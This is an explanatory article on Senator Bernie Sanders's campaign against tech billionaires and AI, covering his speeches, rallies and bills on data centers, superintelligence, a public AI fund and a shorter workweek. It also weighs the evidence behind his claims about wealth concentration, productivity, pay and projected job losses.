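# Bernie Sanders on tech oligarchs, AI and the concentration of economic power

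## Whom Sanders calls oligarchs, and how AI entered the charge

Bernie Sanders is an independent US senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats and has twice run for their presidential nomination. He argues that a few billionaires are building artificial intelligence for themselves, and that without political action it will widen inequality and concentrate power. He wants workers and the public to own a share of the earnings from AI, and in June 2026 he introduced a bill to place half the stock of large AI companies in a public fund. He is also the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the labor committee).

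Sanders has long spoken about inequality. In December 2010 he held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to protest an extension of tax cuts for the wealthy. The extension passed, but the speech made him a national figure (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He returned to the theme during the pandemic, in *Sanders Senate Floor Speech on the Growing Wealth of the Billionaire Class*. In 2025 "oligarch" became a central word in his speeches, and he published a book called *Fight Oligarchy*.

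### What makes a billionaire an oligarch

Sanders uses "oligarch" to mean a very rich person who turns wealth into control over the economy, the media and government. He explained the idea at length in a Senate speech on 11 February 2025, "What the Oligarchs Really Want", which appears in the Congressional Record under the heading *Trump Administration* (Sanders, 2025). He named Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta; and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He said their combined wealth was $903 billion, more than the poorer half of Americans owned, and had grown by $215 billion since Donald Trump's election three months earlier.

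Sanders then described the influence these men's money buys. Musk owned Twitter, Zuckerberg had Facebook and Instagram, and Bezos had the Washington Post and the streaming site Twitch. Sanders said that they and others like them finance politicians in both parties. At the time, Musk also held power inside the government and was trying to dismantle federal agencies that Congress had created. Sanders called today's oligarchs "our modern-day Kings". He said they think wealth, technical mastery and high intelligence give them an "absolute right to rule", much as English kings once ruled by divine right.

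Some of these charges are better supported than others. Newspaper ownership and the size of campaign donations are matters of record. But Sanders quoted nobody to support his claim that oligarchs believe they have a right to rule. The closest evidence came a year later from Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, who said at Stanford that tech billionaires think they would have been "heroic conquerors" in another era. Gambino's *'Slow this thing down'* quotes him as adding, "That's what they tell me," though he named none of them. The claim that oligarchs control the government is the weakest. In the February 2025 speech, Sanders listed Meta among the media companies that Trump had sued and said it had settled for $25 million. The settlement looks more like a company's attempt to placate a president than a sign that its owner directs him.

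"Billionaire" is a narrower word that refers only to a person's wealth. A billionaire who stayed out of politics and owned no part of the press would not fit the definition of an oligarch, though Sanders often speaks of "the billionaire class" and "the oligarchs" as if they were the same people. A monopolist dominates a market, which can be done without a politician's help. Sanders separated market power from political power at a rally in Salt Lake City on 13 April 2025, which the Utah news site Gephardt Daily (2025) transcribed. He first complained that in sector after sector a handful of corporations decide what gets made and what it costs. He then complained about campaign money, saying that Musk had given $270 million to elect Trump and received a powerful government post as his reward. Breaking up companies might address the first complaint. Sanders wanted to address the second by overturning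 *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let corporations spend without limit on elections.

The people Sanders names have changed along with his subject. In October 2025, his Senate office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* named Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, alongside Musk and Zuckerberg. Later that year, in remarks about jobs and AI quoted by The Independent, Sanders named Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. At a press conference with union leaders in April 2026, he named Ellison but not Thiel, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). In December, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) listed six men whom Sanders regularly calls "AI oligarchs": Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Thiel and Sam Altman, the chief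 executive of OpenAI.

Sanders's list of oligarchs leaves out Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though both run leading AI companies. He tends to cite them in support of his case instead. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from his Senate office, presents both as executives who would favor slowing down if others did the same. Musk belongs to both groups. The press release quotes him on his "AI nightmares" a few paragraphs after Sanders attacks Big Tech oligarchs.

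### The Fighting Oligarchy tour

Ten days after the February 2025 speech, Sanders began the Fighting Oligarchy tour, a series of rallies against billionaire power, in Omaha, Nebraska, on 21 February. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, put the crowd at more than 3,400, while another count was 2,500. He deliberately went to conservative areas. In *Can Trumpism be defeated?*, an article for the Guardian, he wrote that only a grassroots movement in every state could defeat Trumpism, not politicians in Washington. On 8 March, about 9,000 people came to hear him in Warren, Michigan. "You look around—who else is doing it? No one," he told the Associated Press in an interview for *At 83 years old, Bernie Sanders is launching a one-man resistance tour* (Peoples, 2025).

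Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, soon joined Sanders for a western leg of the tour that began on 20 March. The crowds grew, with 34,000 people in Denver, 36,000 in Los Angeles and 20,000 in Salt Lake City. Total attendance had passed 100,000 by the middle of April, and one running count stood at about 261,000 in November 2025. The 2026 rallies were much smaller, with recorded attendances between 1,000 and 1,700. Sanders often shared the stage at these rallies with candidates, including Abdul El-Sayed, who has since won a Senate seat in Michigan.

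In 2025, Sanders said that oligarchy had already arrived. "We are living today in an oligarchic form of society," he told the Los Angeles crowd (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), he said he had used the term for years, but that for some people it had been "an abstraction" until they saw billionaires at work in Trump's government. He also blamed the Democrats for turning their backs on the working class.

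Sanders did not mention AI in the Salt Lake City speech. The closest he came was a remark that "new technologies are going to make us even richer", which he offered as a reason why no American child should go hungry. He described Musk as a donor and a cutter of public agencies, and did not bring up Musk's AI business. Thirteen months later, at a tour rally in Maine on 24 May 2026, which Fox Business covered in *Bernie Sanders warns of 'the most transformative economic revolution'*, he warned that AI and robotics could replace American workers if billionaires who put profit first control them. He also said that children were getting "lonelier and lonelier" and spoke about the harm that AI companions might do to them. Sanders had been speaking about AI outside the tour since the previous autumn, so he may well have raised the theme at an earlier stop.

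### How AI became the main theme

Sanders's turn to AI began in the Senate on 6 October 2025, when he released "The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers", a report by his labor committee staff. The report estimated that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. In February 2026 he spent several days in California, where he helped launch a campaign in Los Angeles for a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, met tech executives whom he declined to name, and appeared with Khanna at Stanford. At Stanford, Gambino reports, Sanders said that "AI and robotics are neither good nor bad" and that the question was whether a handful of billionaires or the general public would benefit. Khanna shared his worry about tech wealth but wanted to "steer" AI, whereas Sanders wanted to halt the construction of data centers. Within a week Sanders gave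 a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which he called AI the start of the most profound technological revolution in world history. On 18 June he introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (the Fund Act), his bill for a public stake in the large AI companies.

Sanders's diagnosis hardly changed during this period. In December 2025 he told a conference of democratic socialists that the real cause of the country's problems was "the greed of the oligarchs", in remarks published as *We Have to Create a New Form of Society*. Two months later, in an interview quoted in *Bernie Sanders On AI Investment By Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos* (Gairola, 2026), he said that "these same oligarchs, the same exact people" were pushing AI. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* calls the AI campaign a natural outgrowth of his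 speeches against oligarchy, involving the same men.

AI companies have also given Sanders new evidence for the political half of his charge. Gairola reports that Meta alone planned to spend $65 million in 2026 to back state lawmakers friendly to the industry. Faiz Shakir, one of Sanders's advisers, told The New Republic that more Democrats would speak out if they did not expect the industry to target them in primaries. Shakir has an interest in that explanation, and some Democrats may see more good in AI than he does. But Sanders's charge of oligarchy is about spending on this scale to influence the people who would write the rules.

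Sanders now also accuses oligarchs of wanting to use AI to do without workers altogether. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class*, an op-ed for Fox News, he recalled a ride in a driverless car in San Francisco and argued that "AI oligarchs" want to replace workers in general, not only in particular jobs. He denies opposing the technology, and told The New Republic, "I am not a Luddite."

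### Two bills to halt construction

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in its gains, and that it does not raise utility prices or damage communities and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable rules. Sanders justifies the halt by his objection to oligarchy. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters' views on AI, robotics technology*, he told his constituents that the multibillionaires who own the major AI companies must not "play God", because decisions about AI belong to all Americans.

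On 3 September Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, which would permanently ban AI that far surpasses human abilities and pause other advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. The accusation against oligarchs still appears in the headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026), but it matters less to the case for this bill than to the case for the moratorium bill, since a machine that humans cannot control would be dangerous whoever owned it.

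### Where he stands in December 2026

On Wednesday 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI is "a national emergency". His statement had no legal force because, as Gioino points out, only the president can declare such an emergency, and no vote followed the speech. But he now put human survival ahead of his economic concerns. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported from the prepared text that he would say the stakes went beyond the economy to human survival, and would cite the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction. In the headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he warns of a threat to the "very future existence of the human race". He still spoke about lost jobs, privacy, democracy and the well-being of children. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might prove misplaced,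 but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

Sanders now invoked the oligarchs mainly to explain why Congress had done so little. Giella quotes him urging colleagues to stand up to the oligarchs' "hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying efforts." Sanders contrasted that money with the November midterm elections, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, by Giella's count. Those results support Sanders's claim that the public wants restraint. They also suggest that the industry's money buys less than the word "oligarchy" implies, at least when voters decide a question directly rather than leaving it to Congress.

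The same elections gave the Democrats both chambers. Sanders is due to chair the labor committee again, which will let him hold hearings, and he plans to reintroduce the superintelligence ban when the new Congress meets in January. His committee may not handle the bill, because the existing version went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, where it has not moved. Any bill that passes both chambers will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

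## The argument that AI will deepen inequality

Sanders argues from four premises: a few very rich people own AI and direct its development, they invest in it to replace workers and gain power, earlier gains in productivity went to people at the top, and AI will displace workers on a large scale. He concludes that unless Congress acts, AI will make the richest people richer and more powerful while most others lose. He made most of this argument in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and his staff supplied the historical figures.

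### Who owns and directs AI

According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans are "all AI oligarchs" and together have more than $2.9 trillion, more than the bottom 59% of households own. The Federal Reserve's figures contradict that comparison. According to *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*, the poorer half of households alone had $4.15 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 and $4.28 trillion in the second.

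For the percentages in the staff report *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), Sanders's committee staff took billionaires' fortunes from Forbes and everyone else's wealth from Realtime Inequality, a database that grew out of Blanchet, Saez and Zucman's *Real-Time Inequality* (2022). Saez and Zucman explain in *The Rise of Income and Wealth Inequality in America* (2020) why their numbers differ from the Fed's. The Fed counts cars and other durable goods as wealth, along with pensions that governments have promised but not funded, while Saez and Zucman leave both out. The Fed also counts households, whereas they count adults or tax units, so a grown child living with parents becomes a separate unit, often with little wealth.

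Estimates of poorer Americans' wealth depend heavily on how it is measured. In September 2025, Sanders's staff calculated that Elon Musk's $400 billion exceeded the combined wealth of the bottom 52% of Americans. The Federal Reserve's estimate for the bottom half at the time was about $4.1 trillion, or about ten times Musk's fortune.

The two methods agree much more closely about the top. Once Saez and Zucman had matched the definitions, both gave the richest tenth 77% to 78% of all wealth in 2018. CBS News reported from the Fed's data that the top 1% held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1989 and roughly as much as the bottom 90% combined. Sanders writes in *Yes, the rich must start paying their fair share of taxes* that the top 1% own more than the bottom 93%, which is not far off. His claim that wealth is highly concentrated is well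 supported, but his claims about the eight men and the 59% are much weaker.

Stock ownership is a better guide than overall wealth to who would collect the profits from AI. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the bottom half of households held 1.1% of stocks and mutual funds in early 2026. The next 40% held 11.6%, down from a peak of 21.2% in 2002, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth.

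Retirement accounts give many households outside the top 1% a share of AI companies' profits. The top 0.1% held only 1.2% of defined-contribution pensions (accounts such as 401(k)s, whose value depends on investments), and the rest of the top 1% held 10.6%, according to Federal Reserve data. The other 99% of households therefore owned almost nine tenths of this money, and many of them own a small stake in Nvidia or Microsoft through an index fund. But these savers have almost no say in how the companies are run, because the fund's manager usually casts the votes and some founders keep control whatever savers own. Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares.

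OpenAI and Anthropic fit the premise less well. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has controlled the company and owned about a quarter of it. Altman, whom Sanders counts among the oligarchs, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no stock in OpenAI. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements formally separate control from personal wealth, but both companies depend on very rich investors, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The companies have also made fortunes for their staff. Guggenheim, who writes WP Intelligence's newsletter on AI, describes many of their employees as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Ownership therefore extends beyond eight men but is still far from being shared by the general public.

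Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them without an American billionaire's permission. This counts against the Fund Act summary's claim that, as things stand, only a handful of billionaires will control the technology. But running these models still requires chips and data centers, which many users would have to rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

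### Why the owners invest

In *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, an October 2025 op-ed for Fox News, Sanders asked whether Musk, Ellison, Zuckerberg and Bezos were investing in AI to help people who live paycheck to paycheck, and answered, "Maybe. But I doubt it." In February he told the Senate to listen to the industry's leaders. Musk had said that "AI and robots will replace all jobs", Bill Gates that humans "won't be needed for most things", and Amodei that AI was "a general labor substitute for humans."

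A forecast of job loss does not show that the forecaster wants it. Sanders himself wrote in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that Amodei had "warned" about the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which suggests that Amodei was raising a concern, not describing a plan. In a longer remark that the staff report quotes, Musk described a world in which machines provide any goods and services people want. He may be naive about that, but the remark is not an admission that he wants to harm workers.

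Sanders told the Senate that OpenAI's mission is to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." OpenAI's 2018 charter uses those words to define artificial general intelligence. The mission it states is to ensure that this technology benefits all of humanity, which Sanders left out. Still, OpenAI does intend to build such systems, and it defines them by how well they do economically valuable work compared with humans.

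The staff found better evidence in what companies tell customers and investors. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, promises to cut customers' driver costs by 24% to 40% and lists "no workers compensation" among the advantages. Artisan, a startup, advertises with the slogan "stop hiring humans", and another, Mechanize, measures its potential market by the total income that workers earn. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. One quotation is weaker evidence. In their report's summary, the staff quote UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls", next to a figure for employee buyouts. The full sentence, which appears later in the report, ends with "to the best resource", so the company was talking about routing calls.

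These statements establish a motive to cut labor costs, which is ordinary for a business. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders asked why any company would hire a person if AI could cut its labor costs by 80% to 90%. Aurora promises far smaller savings, but the point still applies. If the savings are large enough, companies will take them because their competitors will, whatever Musk or Bezos privately hopes for.

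There is less evidence that the owners are seeking power. Sanders's best quotation comes from Ellison, who predicted that under constant AI surveillance "citizens will be on their best behavior". Ellison plainly foresaw a great deal of power over ordinary people, but we can't infer from his prediction why he invests.

### Who gained from productivity since 1973

The staff calculated that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. They concluded that the gains had gone "almost exclusively to those at the top." The figures come from three official series that measure different things.

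The pay figure is average weekly earnings, before benefits, for production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up most of the private workforce. Their average week shrank by about 8%, from about 37 hours to about 34, while the $30 fall in weekly pay is only about 3% of what they now earn. Pay per hour therefore rose slightly, even on the staff's own numbers. The profit figure is a national total, and the number of workers and companies has grown a great deal since 1973. The economy grew by around 300% in real terms over the same years, so profits outpaced it, but by much less than the contrast with one worker's pay suggests.

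Economists also disagree about how to adjust for inflation. The consumer price index, the usual choice for wages, has risen faster since 1973 than the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which the Fed prefers. With the second index, the small fall in weekly pay becomes a clear rise. Productivity statistics use another index, for the prices of what businesses produce, and those prices have risen more slowly than consumer prices. Part of the gap between pay and productivity therefore comes from adjusting them with different measures of inflation.

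Benefits are the other point of dispute. Employers now spend much more on health insurance than they did in 1973, and weekly earnings don't include that spending. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?*, Martin Feldstein (2008) argued that total compensation, adjusted using the prices of business output, had kept pace with productivity. But he measured average compensation, which is raised by chief executives' pay. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay*, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel (2015) found that the median worker's hourly compensation, even including benefits, rose only about 9% between 1973 and 2014, while productivity rose 72%.

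The staff also cite the RAND Corporation's finding that $79 trillion in "wealth" moved from the bottom 90% to the top 1% over 50 years, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office used the same word in publicizing the study. But RAND measured income, and the $79 trillion is the difference between what the bottom 90% earned and what they would have earned if the distribution had stayed as it was in 1975. Such estimates are sensitive to method because tax returns do not cover all national income. *Measuring Income Inequality* explains that economists must make "contestable assumptions" about who receives the rest. This is partly why leading researchers disagree about how much inequality has grown.

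A weaker form of Sanders's historical premise is true, since typical pay has grown, but much more slowly than productivity. The staff report includes only a paragraph on the evidence most relevant to AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the falling relative pay of workers who did routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. Their estimate links the rise in wage inequality to automation itself, which the chart of pay and productivity cannot do.

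### Where the figure of 100 million jobs comes from

The staff used ChatGPT to estimate future job losses. They took 15,638 detailed tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET, a federal catalog of the work done in each occupation. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model put each task into one of four classes: impossible to automate within ten years, possible with a human in the loop, partly automatable, or fully automatable. The staff then turned the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones. They converted that score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the occupation's 2023 employment.

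The percentage was 89% for fast food and counter workers, or 3.3 million jobs. It was 64% for accountants, 47% for truck drivers and 40% for registered nurses. The total across all occupations was 97 million, nearly two thirds of the jobs in the government's 2023 count.

The weak step in the staff's calculation is inferring job losses from the tasks that could be automated. If software could do 40% of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, or the same nurses might see more patients. If accounting became cheaper, more small businesses might buy it. The calculation leaves out these responses, as well as wages, the price of robots, regulation, and jobs that do not exist yet. GPT-4.1's ratings were plausible, but they were not based on any special knowledge of the next ten years, and the staff reported no test of them against past automation.

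Labor economists' earlier estimates of how many jobs automation threatens differed widely. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for the variety of tasks within each occupation and estimated 9%.

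The staff acknowledged much of this. "The reality is no one knows exactly what will happen," they wrote, and they called the result "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Sanders has been less careful. In February, without mentioning ChatGPT, he told the Senate about "a well-researched report finding" that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost.

### What has happened to employment so far

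Sanders also cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. Sanders included the word "relative" in his February speech but left it out of his later Fox News op-ed, which reported a 16% decline. A relative decline means that one group did worse than another, which can happen while both are growing.

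In August 2026 the three economists published a revision with more data. The gap had widened to 19%, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced the result with the words "No Widespread Displacement".

Other researchers have looked for the damage in unemployment figures, with mixed results. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear employment signal in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for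 the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs any faster.

These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. If companies adjust by not hiring, young people will be affected first and layoffs will stay low. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also think this pattern may be emerging. The evidence is consistent with an early effect on entry-level hiring. That effect is far smaller than the staff's projection of 97 million, but the projection covers ten years from 2025, so data from the first year cannot disprove it.

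Economists have become more worried about AI's future effects. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement, announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They named large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They called for preparation but did not estimate job losses. The signers also asked for AI that "complements humans", and Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among them. His signature is some evidence against the claim that AI's leaders want to replace workers, although signing a statement requires very little of him.

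Economists disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania co-wrote "GPTs are GPTs", the study on which Sanders's staff modeled their task ratings. "I don't think AI has hit the labor market yet," he said in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, adding, "but I think it's coming".

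### Political money, and what the conclusion needs

Sanders argues that the owners' wealth also protects them from regulation. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, he wrote that the AI industry had already spent more than $185 million to make sure government does nothing. He did not break the figure down. The largest known fund is Leading the Future, a political action committee that said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic, by contrast, pledged $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI.

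The $185 million is less than a hundredth of 1% of the eight men's $2.9 trillion, so the owners could multiply their political spending many times over with little effect on their wealth. That helps Sanders's case, but it is less clear what they get for the money. In July 2025, according to the staff report, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, a heavy defeat for the companies that wanted it. The same bill expanded tax breaks for investment by $360 billion over ten years, which the staff call a subsidy for automation. But those breaks go to any business that buys equipment, and business groups wanted them long before the AI boom.

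The argument that AI will widen inequality requires fewer assumptions than Sanders makes. If AI moves some national income from wages to profits, and shareholders receive it in proportion to the stock they own today, about $87 of every $100 moved would go to the richest tenth of households and about $1 to the poorest half. Slower hiring and weaker bargaining power could be enough to cause this shift, without anyone intending it and without the loss of 97 million jobs. But the argument does assume that AI will favor owners over workers, which the employment data of 2026 only begin to suggest, and that taxes and public spending will not reverse the shift.

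Sanders's claim about power needs other evidence, because it depends on who controls the companies' decisions and how much their money influences Congress. The few founders with voting control matter much more to both questions than the richest tenth of households do.

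## What Sanders wants workers and the public to own

Sanders makes three demands that he often combines in speeches. He wants employers to pass on the gains from AI as shorter hours and better pay. He wants workers to own part of the companies that employ them. And he wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. These proposals would help different people, and the most ambitious of them, the Fund Act, would give employees no stock.

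### Shorter hours without a pay cut

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff recommended a 32-hour standard workweek with no loss in pay in their October 2025 report. They argued that the standard week is still 40 hours even though American workers produce over 400% more than in the 1940s. On 8 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Mark Takano of California announced a bill to shorten the workweek in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*.

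The bill would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years, though longer weeks would remain legal. It would also require time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. Employers could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change, according to Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*.

Someone who earns $800 for 40 hours makes $20 an hour. The same $800 for 32 hours is $25 an hour, a 25% raise. If AI has made that person 25% more productive, the employer pays no more for the same output, and the worker gets the whole gain as free time. If it hasn't, labor becomes more expensive, and the employer has more reason to replace the worker with software.

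According to Sataua, the sociologist Juliet Schor estimated that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million Americans, or 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. The bill covers only employees with a right to overtime, which excludes many salaried professionals, whose office work is among the most exposed to AI. The staff would abolish those exclusions.

The staff also proposed a "robot tax", an excise tax on AI and automation, with the revenue going to workers harmed by the technology. They gave no rate and did not say which machines or software it would cover. Their plan to end tax breaks for automation is more concrete, and they expected it to raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Both measures would make machines more expensive relative to workers, offsetting some of the incentive to automate that a shorter work week creates.

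### What the unions asked for

On 16 April 2026 Sanders held a press conference at the Capitol with the leaders of several large unions. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), said that the working class "has to get our fair share", and Axios noted that he had been pressing for a 32-hour week. Fain compared AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. He said politicians had promised prosperity and retraining, but the agreement destroyed millions of jobs. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, urged workers to fight for protections in their contracts and urged Congress to write safeguards into law, according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted national rules and asked "Why should we be doing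 this contract by contract", according to the union's account.

In these accounts, no union leader asked for stock in AI companies. Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, quotes Fain as promising that workers would not become "an adjunct to the tool of AI", which is a demand about how people work. The AFL-CIO's agenda that spring was similar. Weykamp (2026) reported in *Punching In* that it opposed surveillance in bathrooms, taking workers' data without consent, and firing by app. A law or a union contract could meet all of these demands without changing who owns the company.

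The AFL-CIO and the UAW both endorsed the shorter week, according to *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, a fact sheet from Sanders's office. Because construction workers build data centers, the unions were less united behind his moratorium on them, which he had promoted at the April event. By June the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and other union leaders were making clear that they did not support the moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

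### Stock and board seats for employees

Sanders's staff went further than the unions and proposed requiring large companies to distribute at least 20% of their stock to workers over ten years, through Democratic Employee Ownership Funds. Workers would also elect at least 45% of the board. A separate loan program, with at least $10 billion, would help workers buy the businesses that employ them.

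The staff cite Germany as a model for the board seats. Employees there fill a third to half of the seats on larger companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. With 45% of the seats, American workers' directors would lose a vote if all the shareholders' directors opposed them, but they could win with the support of only a few.

Employee ownership would do little for many of the people Sanders worries about. If a freight company replaced a driver with Aurora's self-driving system, Aurora's worker stock would go to Aurora's employees, and the freight company's would go to its remaining employees. The staff partly address this by proposing that companies pay workers they lay off because of AI a "substantial severance in the form of equity." But that would not help people who had already lost their jobs or graduates whom nobody hired. There could be many such graduates,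 since the early evidence points more to slower hiring than to layoffs.

Worker stock in an AI company would give nothing to people who work elsewhere. A public school teacher or a self-employed plumber would have no employer with shares to distribute. The most valuable shares would probably go to employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom are already rich. A public fund could pay people regardless of where they work or whether they have a job.

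### The argument from collective knowledge

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, Sanders based the public's claim on the argument that companies made their AI models from humanity's books, songs, computer code, research and conversations. He cited Sam Altman's remark that AI models learned from our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". His principle is that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." In a Senate speech on 1 June 2026, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, he added tweets, TikTok videos and Reddit comments to the list and said that the richest people in the world had stolen this work.

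The charge of theft does not fit well with the idea of a public resource. If a company stole a novelist's book, it owes the novelist, but paying every American the same amount would give her no more than a neighbor who never published anything. If the book belongs to a common stock of knowledge that anyone may learn from, it is hard to see how using it is theft. Sanders wants equal payments, so he has to treat the book as common knowledge. But people use common knowledge for profit all the time. A drug company relies on generations of published chemistry, and the public usually collects its share through taxes, without owning half the company.

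Unlike the drug company, AI developers copied people's work in bulk, and their products can now compete with those people. This gives writers and programmers a stronger complaint than chemists have, but it is mainly a reason to pay them for their work.

It is also unclear why contributing the data should earn half the equity, and Sanders offers no calculation of how to divide it among contributors. An equal split would be a natural rule if the public supplied the data, the company supplied everything else, and neither could make anything alone. But engineers, investors and chip makers are indispensable too. If each counts as a separate party, the public's share falls to a fifth or less, depending on how many others are counted.

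His better reason for choosing half is control. In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said that half the representation at each company mattered more than the money, because the public's representatives could then refuse harmful projects. A 10% stake would share the wealth but give the public little power to block projects. His case for half therefore depends on his argument about oligarchs' power, which would apply even to a company that had paid for all its training data.

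The argument also doesn't justify limiting the benefits to Americans. Sanders writes that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but his bill would pay "the American people". Writers in Kenya and Germany also contributed to the training data. Congress has practical reasons to start in the United States, since it answers to American voters and can most easily tax companies based there, but these reasons don't give Americans a stronger moral claim than Kenyans. Sanders could argue instead that American taxpayers financed much of the underlying research, or that American workers will bear many of the losses, but neither argument depends on humanity's collective knowledge.

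### The comparison with Alaska and Norway

Sanders often points to public funds that already exist. Norway's, built from oil wealth, is worth more than $2 trillion. Alaska's has paid residents a dividend from oil wealth for decades. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven argues that those governments already owned or controlled the oil and did not have to take half the stock of private companies.

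Sanders would reply that knowledge belongs to the public as much as oil does. But a country can sell a barrel of oil only once, so its citizens lose something if they aren't paid for it, whereas training a model on an essay doesn't use up the essay.

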